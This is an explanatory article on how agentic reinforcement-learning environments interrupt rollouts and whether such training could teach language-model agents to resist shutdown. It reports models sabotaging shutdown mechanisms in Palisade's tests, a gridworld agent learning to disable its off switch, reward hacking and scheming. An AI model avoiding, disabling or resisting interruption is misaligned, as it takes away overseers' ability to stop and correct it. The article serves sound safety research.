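# How Often Agentic Reinforcement Learning Environments Interrupt the Agent

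## Agent training and the argument about interruption

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a language model to carry out long tasks with tools, such as fixing a bug in a software project. The model works through the task on its own, a program scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with earlier training, in which each exercise consisted of one prompt and one answer. An agent acts many times, its actions change the state of a machine, and it sees only part of that state.

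An attempt at a task normally ends when the agent finishes, but it can also end because the agent reaches a turn limit, a machine crashes, or an engineer needs the hardware for another job. AI safety researchers worry that capable systems may resist being switched off, and training is one place where a system could learn to do so. If an agent loses reward each time its work is interrupted, it might learn to prevent interruptions.

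### How an agent learns from a group of attempts

Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes an agent as a language model running in a loop. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty function. The model receives an instruction and a description of its tools, then writes some reasoning and, usually, a command. A surrounding program runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, and adds the output to the text the model reads next. This exchange is one turn. After each turn, the program checks whether to stop, for example because the model has declared the job complete, the tests pass, or the attempt has reached its maximum number of turns.

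A rollout, which many papers call a "trajectory", is one complete attempt, from first prompt to final score. The environment consists of the task, the tools, the machine state and the scoring rule. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of how agent training assigns credit to individual actions, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns per rollout. In one software-engineering setup that the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes).

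Environments often give the agent a single outcome reward at the end of a rollout, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Some also reward partial progress. Zhang and colleagues formally define the reward as a value for completing the task, possibly smaller values for intermediate progress, and zero in every other case. So unless the designers decide otherwise, a rollout that crashes one turn before the fix is ready gets the same reward as a hopeless one.

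The training system runs each task several times because the model picks its words partly at random, so its attempts differ. These attempts form a rollout group. Each attempt gets a fresh sandbox so that it cannot damage another's files, and according to Wolfe, a single update may need thousands of sandboxes at once.

Training then compares the rollouts in each group. In the simplest case, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. For example, in a group of four rollouts of the bug-fixing task, A, B and C pass the tests and earn 1 each. D was on course to pass, but a time limit stopped it, so it earns 0. The group mean is 0.75, so A, B and C each have an advantage of +0.25 and D has −0.75.

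The algorithm changes the model in proportion to these numbers. Written for a group of $N$ rollouts, the basic rule (REINFORCE, which dates from 1992) is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i-\bar{R}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar{R}$ is the group mean. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the model's own actions in rollout $i$ more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. In the example, the update pushes against D's actions three times as hard as it pushes in favor of A's, regardless of why D earned 0.

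It also does not record which of D's actions mattered. Chenchen Zhang explains that methods of this family give every token in a rollout the same advantage. If D spent forty sensible turns finding the bug and then launched one very slow command, the update discourages the sensible turns as well as the command.

Training systems differ in how they handle this. Many divide the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes how much a single crashed rollout counts. Wolfe reports that GLM-5.2's developers replaced group comparison with a critic, a second network that estimates advantages from individual rollouts. Engineers can also apply a loss mask, which keeps all or part of a rollout from changing the model. If they mask D and recompute the mean over A, B and C, that mean is 1, all three advantages are 0, and the group does not change the model.

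### Five premises

The older argument for expecting shutdown resistance is based on an agent's goals, with little reference to its training. A system pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it once someone switches the system off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned the idea into a theorem, which Thorstad (2026) restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In the theorem, someone may press a button that shuts the agent down, and the agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. Given six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, an agent that prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed will reliably act to prevent the press.

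Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it shows much about real systems. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and some of these may count against staying on. So even if staying on would help with one goal, the agent may not choose it. Thorstad is mainly concerned with arguments about existential catastrophe, but his point applies more widely, because predicting how a particular model will act requires evidence about the goals that model has acquired.

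Tests on finished models have produced only a little evidence of self-preservation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies and rates both as weak positive evidence. It concludes that neither can yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler behavior triggered by the scenario's design.

Training is the other place to look. Call anything that stops, resets or freezes a rollout before the agent ends it an interruption-like event. For training to teach an agent to protect itself from such events, and for that lesson to matter later, five things have to be true:

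1. Training contains events that stop rollouts early.
2. Their cost reaches the model's update.
3. The agent's actions can change how likely the events are.
4. The agent sometimes tries such actions during training.
5. What it learns carries over to shutdown when people use the model.

Real training systems very likely stop some rollouts before the agent declares itself done. Wolfe lists a maximum number of steps among the ordinary stopping conditions, and quotes a team that launched 512 containers in parallel at each training iteration, which crashed the software that managed them. It is less clear how often rollouts are interrupted. If they never were, the algorithm would have no experience of interruption to learn from, and any resistance to it in the finished model would need another explanation. If only one rollout in ten thousand were interrupted, the algorithm would have very little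 to learn from.

Interruptions could also be frequent and still teach the agent nothing if engineers mask every interrupted rollout, or discard it and rerun the task, because the lost reward then never enters the update. The relevant measure is exposure, the share of rollouts in which an interruption-like event occurs and the lost reward enters the update.

The agent's influence over the event matters just as much. If D's machine fails for reasons unrelated to anything D did, the update pushes against whatever D happened to be doing. In the next group, the same kind of failure hits a rollout that was doing something else. Over many groups, these accidental pushes tend to cancel. They slow learning, but they don't favor any behavior that avoids the failure, because no such behavior exists. If slow commands cause the timeouts, however, rollouts that use quick commands survive more often, and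 the update consistently favors quick commands, even if the agent doesn't know what a timeout is.

Even when an agent could avoid interruptions, training can reinforce avoidance only if the agent avoids one in some rollout, because the update rule acts on actions the model took. If a training run contains a script that kills slow jobs, and the agent could disable the script but never does, the algorithm has no such action to reward. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, a report by the research group Palisade, cites the range of strategies that models explore during training in discussing why some models circumvented a shutdown mechanism. That exploration may not often include tampering with the means of stopping a rollout. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses AI systems that aim at whatever training selects for, such as reward. It contrasts them with schemers, which seek the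 same thing only as a means to a long-term goal of their own, and suggests that the schemers' extra step of reasoning might atrophy if training never uses it. If the same is true here, an agent that never has occasion to fend off an interruption might lose some of whatever tendency it had to do so.

The last premise, that the habit transfers, may be the most open to dispute. An agent that has learned to run short commands before the clock expires has learned time management, which becomes a safety problem only if the habit carries over to situations where a person wants to switch the agent off. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) offers a theoretical reason to expect some transfer. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent that ends up with one of the goals that fit its training rewards is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice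 in a new situation.

The experimental evidence on transfer is only indirect. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, training models to have no preference between longer and shorter rollouts by penalizing them for repeatedly choosing the same length. They then tested the models in an unfamiliar setting where a model could give something up to influence when shutdown came. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the mean probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. So what a model learns about the length of its rollouts can affect how it treats shutdown elsewhere, at least when the designers aim for that effect. The study did not test whether this also happens when nobody intends it.

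*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* gives some reason to expect less spread beyond training. In that work, models that learned during training to exploit flaws in their scoring also cheated in new settings, but only some of the time, and the researchers found almost no other misbehavior. If timeout avoidance followed the same pattern, it would appear mostly in settings that resemble training.

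If a premise fails, shutdown resistance would not arise in this way, but it could still arise in others. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes one that doesn't require interruptions. Suppose a person wants the agent to shut down, and the agent earns credit for each step toward shutdown because it mistakes a useful step for the goal itself. The agent may then have a reason to stay on and keep collecting credit.

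### Two views of ordinary training

Some researchers expect long outcome-based training to often create the conditions for self-protection. The fullest statement of this view is *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that its author adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. At the start of 2024, the author estimated a 20 to 25% chance of catastrophe from enough outcome-based training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. The author argues that such tasks reward acquiring resources and staying in operation because both help an agent do better. The essay's example is Vending-Bench, a test built around running a business for profit. The author argues that training on a task like that would explicitly select for self-preservation.

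A commenter on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, similarly argued that developers select models for high performance on long tasks, and that a model that never protected its ability to finish would perform much worse. The commenter therefore expected this kind of self-protective reasoning to grow stronger as long-horizon training increased.

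*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a 2026 post, proposes a more specific mechanism. Many training environments may include no simulated user to whom a stuck agent could admit defeat. In those environments giving up is never rewarded, so the agent learns to "never stop, no matter what". The author calls the post speculative and admits having no direct evidence about how environments simulate users. The mechanism also concerns an agent's unwillingness to stop itself, which is different from resisting an outside stop, though one could plausibly contribute to the other.

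The opposing view is that ordinary training almost never teaches anything of the kind. The closest published argument for it comes from Rohin Shah, head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said developers will not run reinforcement learning on year-long rollouts, and perhaps on nothing longer than "a week or a month at most". The natural prediction is then a model that gets whatever reward it can within that period, by cheating if necessary. Shah thinks a model would need much longer-range goals to seek power for its own protection. Short training could plausibly generalize to such goals, in his view, but this should not be the default expectation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has treated it as an open question what could give a model goals that extend beyond the period training directly pressures it to care about.

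Shah's position is compatible with a good deal of local avoidance. An agent that takes every reward available within a week could well learn to avoid a timeout on the third day. He doubts that this would lead to broader ambitions, so his disagreement with the Anthropic essay is largely about transfer. Their views of current training are closer than they look. According to the essay, the problem had not yet appeared because developers had so far done little training on long-term goals in the real world.

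The DeepMind post also supports the sceptics. The team examined a test in which models had sabotaged their own shutdown to finish a set of mathematics problems. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro plainly that allowing shutdown took priority over the problems, it complied in all 1,000 trials. In the discussion below the post, a defender of the findings distinguished a model that protects its current task from one that has learned through training to preserve itself in general. On this reading, protecting the task was enough to explain the results, though the team did not claim to have ruled out general self-preservation.

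The commenter answered that the distinction mattered less than it seemed, because a model could work out again in every session that shutdown would defeat its current task, and the risk would be much the same. The defender replied that clear instructions might then be enough to control it. If the commenter is right, a model could resist shutdown without ever having lost reward to an interruption, so a low rate of interruption in training would be less reassuring than it first appears.

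The Anthropic essay and Shah both reason mainly from how long the tasks last, but length is a poor measure of an agent's exposure to interruption. A ten-minute rollout under a tight turn limit can end in an interruption more often than a week-long rollout on reliable machines, and a long rollout that engineers discard after a crash adds no exposure.

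## Kinds of interruption-like events

A rollout depends on several pieces of software, and a fault or limit in any of them can end it. The harness passes the model's commands to the sandbox and counts the model's turns. A text-generation engine, usually on separate machines, runs the model. A scheduler assigns machines to jobs. Engineers can also stop any of these by hand.

The harness enforces most budget limits. A turn limit caps the number of exchanges, a token limit caps how much text the model may write, a context limit caps how much it can read at once, and a clock limit caps the running time of the whole rollout. The model's input includes the earlier turns, so a long rollout can reach the context limit even if every reply is short. Verifiers, an open-source library for building training environments, has settings for all four limits, according to Prime Intellect's *Environments*,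 the manual for an older version of the library.

Other events arise in the sandbox. A command timeout kills a single command that has run too long, and the rollout normally continues. A sandbox crash takes down the whole container. If a program exceeds its container's memory limit, the system kills the program or the container (an out-of-memory kill). A sandbox provider may also delete a sandbox that has been idle for a set period, which can happen while the agent waits for a slow engine. A "timeout" in a log can refer to any of several time limits. Verifiers alone has separate limits for a single request to the sandbox (ten seconds by default for reading a file), for the lifetime of the container and for the whole rollout.

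In an engine failure, the server crashes, hangs or returns nothing, so the model cannot produce its next reply. Preemption gives a running job's machine to another job, and the rollouts on that machine either terminate or wait to resume.

A reset between episodes ("episode" is the older word for a rollout) destroys the used sandbox and starts a fresh one. In a human stop, an engineer cancels a rollout or a whole job, perhaps because of a bug. *Errors and Limits*, part of the manual for UK AISI's evaluation tool, mentions the simplest case, a person pressing Ctrl+C. In a deliberate shutdown, a person, or a script acting for one, decides that this particular agent should stop working, and the agent may be told. Palisade staged such shutdowns in its tests.

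### Four tests

Whether an agent could learn to avoid an event depends on what causes the event, how visible it is to the agent, how much reward the agent loses when it happens, and how much the agent can influence it.

Error labels do not reliably indicate what caused an error. The sandbox company E2B classifies both timeouts and a lack of disk space as sandbox errors, though an agent can fill a disk by itself. Some apparent faults are intentional. Lee (2026) reports in *The Training Grounds* that the developers of the research agent Step-DeepResearch injected tool errors at a rate of 5 to 10% during training.

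Whether an agent can see an interruption depends on what text reaches the model. A crash that ends the rollout leaves the agent no later turn in which to notice it. The current version of Verifiers records errors and the timing of every model call, so the engineers may know exactly what happened, but the agent doesn't read that record. An agent can learn from events it never sees, as the timeout example in the previous section showed, but seeing one coming lets it respond immediately. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as it could in a fixed time. When its input included the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end.

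An interruption's effect on training depends on how the training system scores it. Ruan, Griggs and colleagues, who connected the SkyRL training library to Harbor, a framework for running and scoring agents, list crashed containers, slow scoring programs, overlong contexts and rate limits among the usual failures. They write that some of these should be retried and others masked. Harbor's sample training code gives a reward of 0 to an attempt that comes back without a score, so a crash can count the same as a wrong answer. The choice can matter a great deal. When Thinking Machines, which sells a model-training service, evaluated Kimi-K2.6 on 500 software tasks with a short context limit, 145 passed, 52 failed and 303 ended in errors. Its pass rate of 29% counts errors as failures. Excluding them would raise the rate to 74%.

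Infrastructure faults can also affect the reward by accident. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkyRL-Agent*, trained a research agent whose web tool relied on a second model to summarize pages. They gave that model too little hardware, and the resulting timeouts contaminated the rollouts. The training curve dipped around iteration 30 and took several steps to recover.

An interruption is exogenous if its probability does not depend on what the agent does, and behavior-contingent if the agent's actions can raise or lower that probability to any degree. An agent may influence an interruption it did not cause. For example, a slow server can push a rollout past its wall-clock limit, but this is less likely if the agent finishes in fewer turns.

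The table applies the tests to ordinary arrangements. Training systems differ, especially in how they score each event.

| Event | Usual cause | Can the agent see it? | Does it cost reward? | Agent's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | Designers' cap and the agent's pace | Beforehand, if the harness reports the count | Yes, if the system scores unfinished work | Strong |
| Token or context limit | Designers' cap or the model's maximum | Beforehand, if the harness reports usage | Yes, if the system scores unfinished work | Strong |
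| Clock limit on the rollout | Designers' cap, slow commands, slow machines | Beforehand, if it knows the limit and can read a clock | Yes, if the system scores unfinished work | Partial |
| Command timeout | Slow or stuck command, overloaded machine | Afterwards, through an error message | Indirectly, through lost time and turns | Usually strong |
| Sandbox crash | Host or provider fault, sometimes the agent's commands | Rarely | Yes, if a missing score counts as 0 | Usually none |
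| Out-of-memory kill | Agent's program, a neighbor's program, a tight limit | Afterwards, if only the program dies | Yes, if it ends the rollout and the system scores it | Strong or slight, depending on whose program it was |
| Engine failure | Overloaded or faulty server | No | Yes, if a missing score counts as 0 | Usually none |
| Preemption | Scheduler | Perhaps afterwards, as a gap in the clock | No, if the system resumes or reruns the work | None |
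| Idle-sandbox expiry | Provider's rule, often with a slow engine | Afterwards, if the next command returns an error | Yes, if the work is lost and the system scores it | Slight |
| Reset between episodes | Routine cleanup | No | No | Only over when the rollout ends |
| Human stop | Engineer's decision | Normally not | Usually not, if the engineer discards the work | Slight, unless its behavior prompted the stop |
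| Deliberate shutdown | Person or script | Often, through a warning or a visible script | Depends on the task's scoring | Possible, if it can reach the mechanism |

### Termination and truncation

Years earlier, researchers who trained agents on games and simulated robots made a related distinction between termination and truncation. Termination means that the task itself has ended, for instance because the robot fell over or reached its goal. Truncation means that something outside the task cut the episode off, usually a time limit that engineers add so that the agent practices from many different starting points.

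The difference matters for algorithms that learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect from its current state. These algorithms improve the estimate by bootstrapping, which means that the target for one state includes the algorithm's own estimate for the next. Let $r$ be the reward for a step, $s'$ the state that follows, $\hat{v}$ the estimate and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. When a time limit exists only for training, the correct target is

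$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and training stops each episode after 300 steps. If the robot would never fall, its expected discounted total without the stop is $1/(1-0.99)=100$. Code that treats the stop as termination gives the last step a target of 1, whereas code that treats it as truncation gives $1+0.99\times100=100$. The robot may be in the same position at step 300 as at step 150, so treating the stop as termination gives the algorithm contradictory targets for one state, and the estimate settles somewhere between them.

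Pardo and colleagues showed the effect on a small grid with a 50-point goal and a 20-point goal in opposite corners, a penalty of 1 point per move and a limit of three steps. An agent that treated timeouts as terminations and had no clock always headed for the nearer goal, even when it could not get there in time. With a clock, it learned to stay still when neither goal was in reach. When the researchers instead bootstrapped at the time limit, the agent headed for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy if the limit exists only in training. With the same correction, the one-legged robot learned from 200-step episodes to hop for at least a million steps.

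Gym, a standard toolkit for such experiments, made this mistake easy for years because it reported a single "done" signal for both kinds of ending. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that its maintainers checked the top four search results for tutorials on one popular algorithm in 2022 and found that only one handled the difference correctly. The maintainers split the signal into "terminated" and "truncated". Under their definitions, a limit that belongs to the task, such as the length of a timed game, still counts as termination, and the agent then needs to know how much time is left. For tasks where the aim is to reach a goal quickly, *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends treating the time limit as a setting to tune, since changing it leaves the problem itself unchanged.

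Much language-model training compares complete rollouts and has no value function, so it avoids the bootstrapping error. But giving a score of 0 to a bug fix that the harness cut off at turn 50 still treats a truncation as a termination. Developers who use a critic, as GLM-5.2's did, also have to deal with the bootstrapping error. Pardo and colleagues apply their correction to every early ending that the task did not cause, so they count both crashes and turn limits as truncations. The four tests are still necessary because the agent can do a lot about a turn limit but usually nothing about a crash.

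### Errors the agent can recover from

The SkyRL-Agent framework divides failures in the agent loop into terminal and recoverable conditions. Terminal conditions, such as exceeding the context window or the maximum number of turns, end the episode immediately. Recoverable conditions include commands that the harness cannot parse and commands with incorrect parameters. The framework responds to these by adding corrective feedback to the conversation, and the agent can try again. Only the terminal conditions are interruption-like events, since a recoverable error uses up a turn but does not end the rollout.

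In the older version of Verifiers, environment designers can list the errors that should stop a rollout, while other tool errors go back to the model as messages. The same malformed command may therefore waste one turn in one environment and end the rollout in another.

Cao and colleagues used SkyRL-Agent to train a software-engineering model with limits of 32,000 context tokens and 50 turns. Their harness warned the agent when it was close to either limit. They masked the rollouts that hit a limit so that the model would not become biased against taking more actions or reasoning for longer. Masking served much the same purpose as bootstrapping at a time limit, but it left rewards and advantages unchanged.

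An interrupted rollout can still affect the update because, in this method, the baseline for each rollout is the mean reward of the other seven in its group. Suppose seven rollouts pass and earn 1, while the eighth runs out of turns and earns 0. Each passing rollout has a baseline of 6/7 and an advantage of 1/7. If the comparison had excluded the eighth rollout, those advantages would be 0. The mask keeps the update from discouraging the interrupted rollout's actions, but the update still favors what the other seven did, including whatever kept them within 50 turns, so training can still penalize interruptions indirectly.

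### Hard cases

Suppose an agent writes a test script containing a loop that never ends. If the harness has a command timeout, it kills the script and returns an error, and the agent can fix the loop on its next turn. Otherwise, the script may run until the clock limit ends the rollout. The log then shows a timeout, as it might for an overloaded machine, but here the agent hit a budget limit through its own mistake. Losing the reward trains it to write loops that finish.

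Running out of memory is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a statistics task on which some models began by installing the standard Python data-science packages. Under tight limits, the container ran out of memory during the installation, before the model had written any of the solution. Other models implemented the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. Either a lighter approach or a higher limit would have avoided the kill, so both the agent and the engineers who set the limit were part of the cause. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, the benchmark that includes the task, have since used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory allowances, and version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0.

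Anthropic also found that most of the tasks that crashed under the strictest limits would have failed anyway. Killing a rollout that would have received 0 reward does not change its reward, so counting kills alone would overstate their effect on reward.

When the operating system kills a process because memory ran out, the log entry may look the same whether the agent or a neighboring rollout used up the memory. Several sandboxes can share one physical machine, and when another rollout's program exhausts the machine's memory, the operating system may kill a process in this one. The agent didn't cause that, but it may slightly lower the risk by using less memory, because Linux tends to kill the process using the most. The neighbor may well be running the same model, but training gives it little reason to leave memory for other rollouts, because it earns no reward for doing so. Training systems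 need rules for telling these cases apart before they decide whether to score, mask or rerun a rollout.

An ordinary reset after success is not an interruption. The agent fixes the bug and declares the job complete, the tests pass, and the system deletes the sandbox. The agent ended the rollout itself and lost no reward. Each rollout has its own sandbox, so counting these resets would put the interruption rate at 100%, and the rate would give no information about what the agent could learn. A reset in the middle of a task does count, because it destroys work the agent was still using. If the scoring program crashes after the agent has finished, the agent may lose its reward without being interrupted.

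## Interruptions an agent can influence and those it cannot

Suppose an agent earns an average reward of $r$ on a task when nothing cuts its rollouts short. An interruption hits each rollout with probability $q$, however well the rollout is going, and the training system gives every interrupted rollout 0. The agent's expected reward is then

$$J=(1-q)\,r$$

Training moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$. The weights determine what the agent does, so both $r$ and $q$ may depend on them, and the product rule gives two terms:

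$$\nabla_\theta J=(1-q)\,\nabla_\theta r-r\,\nabla_\theta q$$

The term containing $\nabla_\theta r$ makes the agent better at the task, and the term containing $\nabla_\theta q$ makes interruptions less likely.

If an interruption is exogenous, the agent's actions don't affect its probability $q$, so $\nabla_\theta q$ is zero and only the task term remains, multiplied by $1-q$. With random crashes in 10% of rollouts, the average update points in the same direction but is 90% as large, so the agent learns the same behavior more slowly and with more noise.

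If the interruption is behavior-contingent, the other term pushes the weights toward any behavior that lowers $q$. Cutting $q$ from 10% to 2% raises $J$ by $0.08\,r$, or 0.004 for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time and 0.076 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. An agent that fails almost every task loses very little when it is interrupted. The pressure to avoid interruptions therefore grows as the agent improves, and on tasks it has nearly mastered there may be little other reward left to gain.

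### Two plans for one task

Suppose an agent can repair a bug in two ways. Plan A attempts the repair directly. It succeeds 60% of the time if nothing interrupts it, and it is interrupted 10% of the time. Plan B puts some effort into avoiding interruption, for instance by splitting a long test run into short pieces that finish before a time limit. It succeeds 58% of the time and is interrupted 2% of the time.

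| Arrangement | Plan A | Plan B | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted rollouts score 0 | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.540 | 0.98 × 0.58 = 0.568 | B |
| The system discards interrupted rollouts | 0.60 | 0.58 | A |
| Interrupted rollouts score 0, and both plans face a 10% risk | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.540 | 0.90 × 0.58 = 0.522 | A |

Plan A is interrupted 10% of the time in every row, so that rate alone is not enough to predict which plan training would favor. In the first row, training would still favor Plan B if its success rate fell to 56%, because $0.98\times0.56$ is about 0.549. An agent can thus learn to do its task somewhat worse if that leads to fewer interruptions.

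The advantage is small compared with the noise. Each rollout earns either 0 or 1, and the plans' average rewards differ by 0.028, so it would take roughly 2,500 rollouts of each plan for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A training run on one task might never be enough to tell the plans apart, but if splitting up test runs helps on thousands of tasks, the small effects add up.

The second row assumes that the system also leaves interrupted rollouts out of the group's mean reward. A system can instead mask those rollouts but count them as 0 in the mean, as the SkyRL-Agent developers did. With this method, if the agent uses the two plans equally often, the update still favors Plan A, but about 15% less strongly.

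Discarding interrupted episodes gives the better plan here because interruptions affect good and bad attempts alike. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post, gives an example in which interruptions depend on the agent's choice. An agent chooses between an action worth 1/2 and one worth 1/3. The poorer action leads to a fork, where one branch is worth 2/3 and the other always ends in an interruption. If the engineers delete every interrupted episode, only the good branch remains in the data and the poorer action appears to be worth 2/3. The agent then switches to it and is interrupted more often. The bias persists when the interruption is very likely but not certain.

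Suppose a coding agent can attempt either an ambitious rewrite or a plain patch. The rewrite hangs until the time limit in half of its rollouts and passes the tests in two-thirds of the rest, so it succeeds one time in three. The patch succeeds half the time. If the system discards the rollouts that hang, the rewrite appears to succeed two-thirds of the time, and training teaches the agent to prefer it. Scoring those rollouts as 0 would correctly favor the patch, because the rewrite caused the hangs. Some developers discard such rollouts, and others score them as 0.

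### A fixed risk at every step

An agent can also lower its chance of interruption without affecting the cause, by choosing a plan with fewer steps. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of interruption, perhaps because the machines fail at a steady rate. A plan with $n$ steps then avoids interruption with probability $0.99^n$. If a 20-step plan succeeds 60% of the time when uninterrupted, its expected reward is $0.99^{20}\times0.60\approx0.49$. A 60-step plan that succeeds 80% of the time has an expected reward of $0.99^{60}\times0.80\approx0.44$. Training favors the short plan whenever the risk exceeds about 0.7% per step, even though the long plan succeeds more often when uninterrupted.

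No action in either plan changes the 1% risk of interruption. The agent controls only how many times it takes that risk, so the interruption is exogenous at each step but behavior-contingent over the whole rollout. If the system discards interrupted rollouts, the comparison returns to 0.60 against 0.80, which favors the long plan. Systems that restart interrupted generation from the beginning can create a related bias toward short answers.

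A 1% risk of interruption per step has the same effect on expected reward as a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, so experiments on discounting give some idea of how language models respond to a steady risk. *ProCredit* (2026), which proposes a method for rewarding progress within agent rollouts, uses the term "length tax" for the value lost when an extra turn delays every later reward and changes nothing else. In its experiments, discounting shortened rollouts at all three levels of task difficulty.

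*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models trained with a discount solved as many mathematics problems as models trained without one, and wrote shorter answers. The experimenters chose each discount from those that had not reduced accuracy during training, so the matching accuracy partly reflects that choice. They also found that too strong a discount pushes the model toward short answers even when it then fails more often, which is similar to the effect of a 1% hazard on the 60-step plan.

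A constant risk of interruption at each step gives the agent a reason to finish early. That may reduce the quality of its work, but it is close to the opposite of an incentive to keep running. The worrying kind of avoidance is possible only if the agent can take an action that lowers the risk at each step.

### Safely interruptible agents

The problem of keeping interruptions from affecting what an agent learns is older than language-model agents. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets 0. Fetching is the more important job, but its average reward is only 0.5, so the robot learns to avoid interruption by staying inside, without resisting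 anyone or disabling anything.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that neither resist interruptions nor seek them. They proposed treating an interruption as a temporary override, during which the agent's actions come from the operator's policy, rather than as part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if, after many overrides, it still learns the behavior that would be best with no further interruptions.

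Whether that happens depends on the learning rule. They compared Q-learning and Sarsa, which both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate toward a target made of the reward just received, $r_t$, and the estimated value of the next state, $s'$:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r_t+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{t+1})$$

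Q-learning computes its update target from the best action available in the next state, even if the agent takes a different one. Sarsa uses $a_{t+1}$, the action the agent actually takes. If an operator forces a poor action on the agent, this lowers Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's.

The proof uses a world with two states and $\gamma=0.5$. In the first state, the agent can stay and get a reward of 0.9 per step, which is worth $0.9/(1-0.5)=1.8$. Or it can move to the second state and get 1 per step, which is worth 2 if it is never interrupted. But in the second state, an operator can force it to take an action with reward 0. If that happens at least half the time, moving there is worth at most $1+0.5\times0.5+0.25\times2=1.75$. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, and the operator never interrupts it. Q-learning still values the move at 2, so the agent keeps going to the second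 state and being interrupted.

Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. When an override occurs, it must compute its target from an action that the agent's own policy would have chosen. The proofs for both algorithms require the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. If the operator always interrupted from the start, the agent would never find out what lies beyond the interruption, so the probability that an interruption takes effect has to start below 1 and rise toward it.

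Two limits of this result matter for language-model agents. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods could easily be made safe. They cite the 1992 REINFORCE paper as an example of these methods, and REINFORCE is the basic rule of language-model training. The result also depends on the interruption being an override that the learning rule can detect. If the system instead ends the rollout and records a reward of 0, the interruption is treated like any other bad outcome, and even Q-learning would learn to avoid it.

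Orseau and Armstrong also noted that indifference to interruption is sometimes the wrong aim, and thought that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution. If a robot's operators switch it off every night at 2 a.m., they want it to put its work in order beforehand. Similarly, a coding agent with a known turn limit should save its progress and submit what it has before it runs out of turns.

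### The off switch in a small grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simple test of this problem. An agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct route runs through a tile where, half the time, an off switch freezes the agent until the episode ends. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so a frozen agent finishes with a score near −100. The agent can also take a longer path and step on a button that disables the switch.

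The researchers trained two agents on this task. A2C learned to press the button. It adjusts its policy directly from the rewards of its own recent behavior, much as language-model training does. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory had predicted.

Rainbow's good behavior depended on a change the researchers made to their code so that it learned from the move the environment carried out, not the move it chose. The two could differ during an interruption, when the agent might choose to go left but the environment would move it up instead, which kept it on the tile. If Rainbow had learned from its chosen move, it would have found that going left from that tile often fails, which would have given it a reason to press the button.

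Leike and colleagues classified policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, as not safely interruptible, but added that a simple change sometimes fixes this. They contrasted on-policy algorithms, which evaluate the policy the agent is following, with off-policy algorithms like Q-learning, which can evaluate a different policy.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether an agent disables its off-switch depends on the objective its algorithm optimizes in the limit, not on this contrast. They trained four algorithms on a smaller version of the off-switch grid. Q-learning left the switch alone, as did an on-policy version of Sarsa that computes its targets from the action the agent would have chosen. Ordinary Sarsa disabled the switch, as did an evolution strategy, which tries many variants of a policy and keeps whatever earns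 the most total reward.

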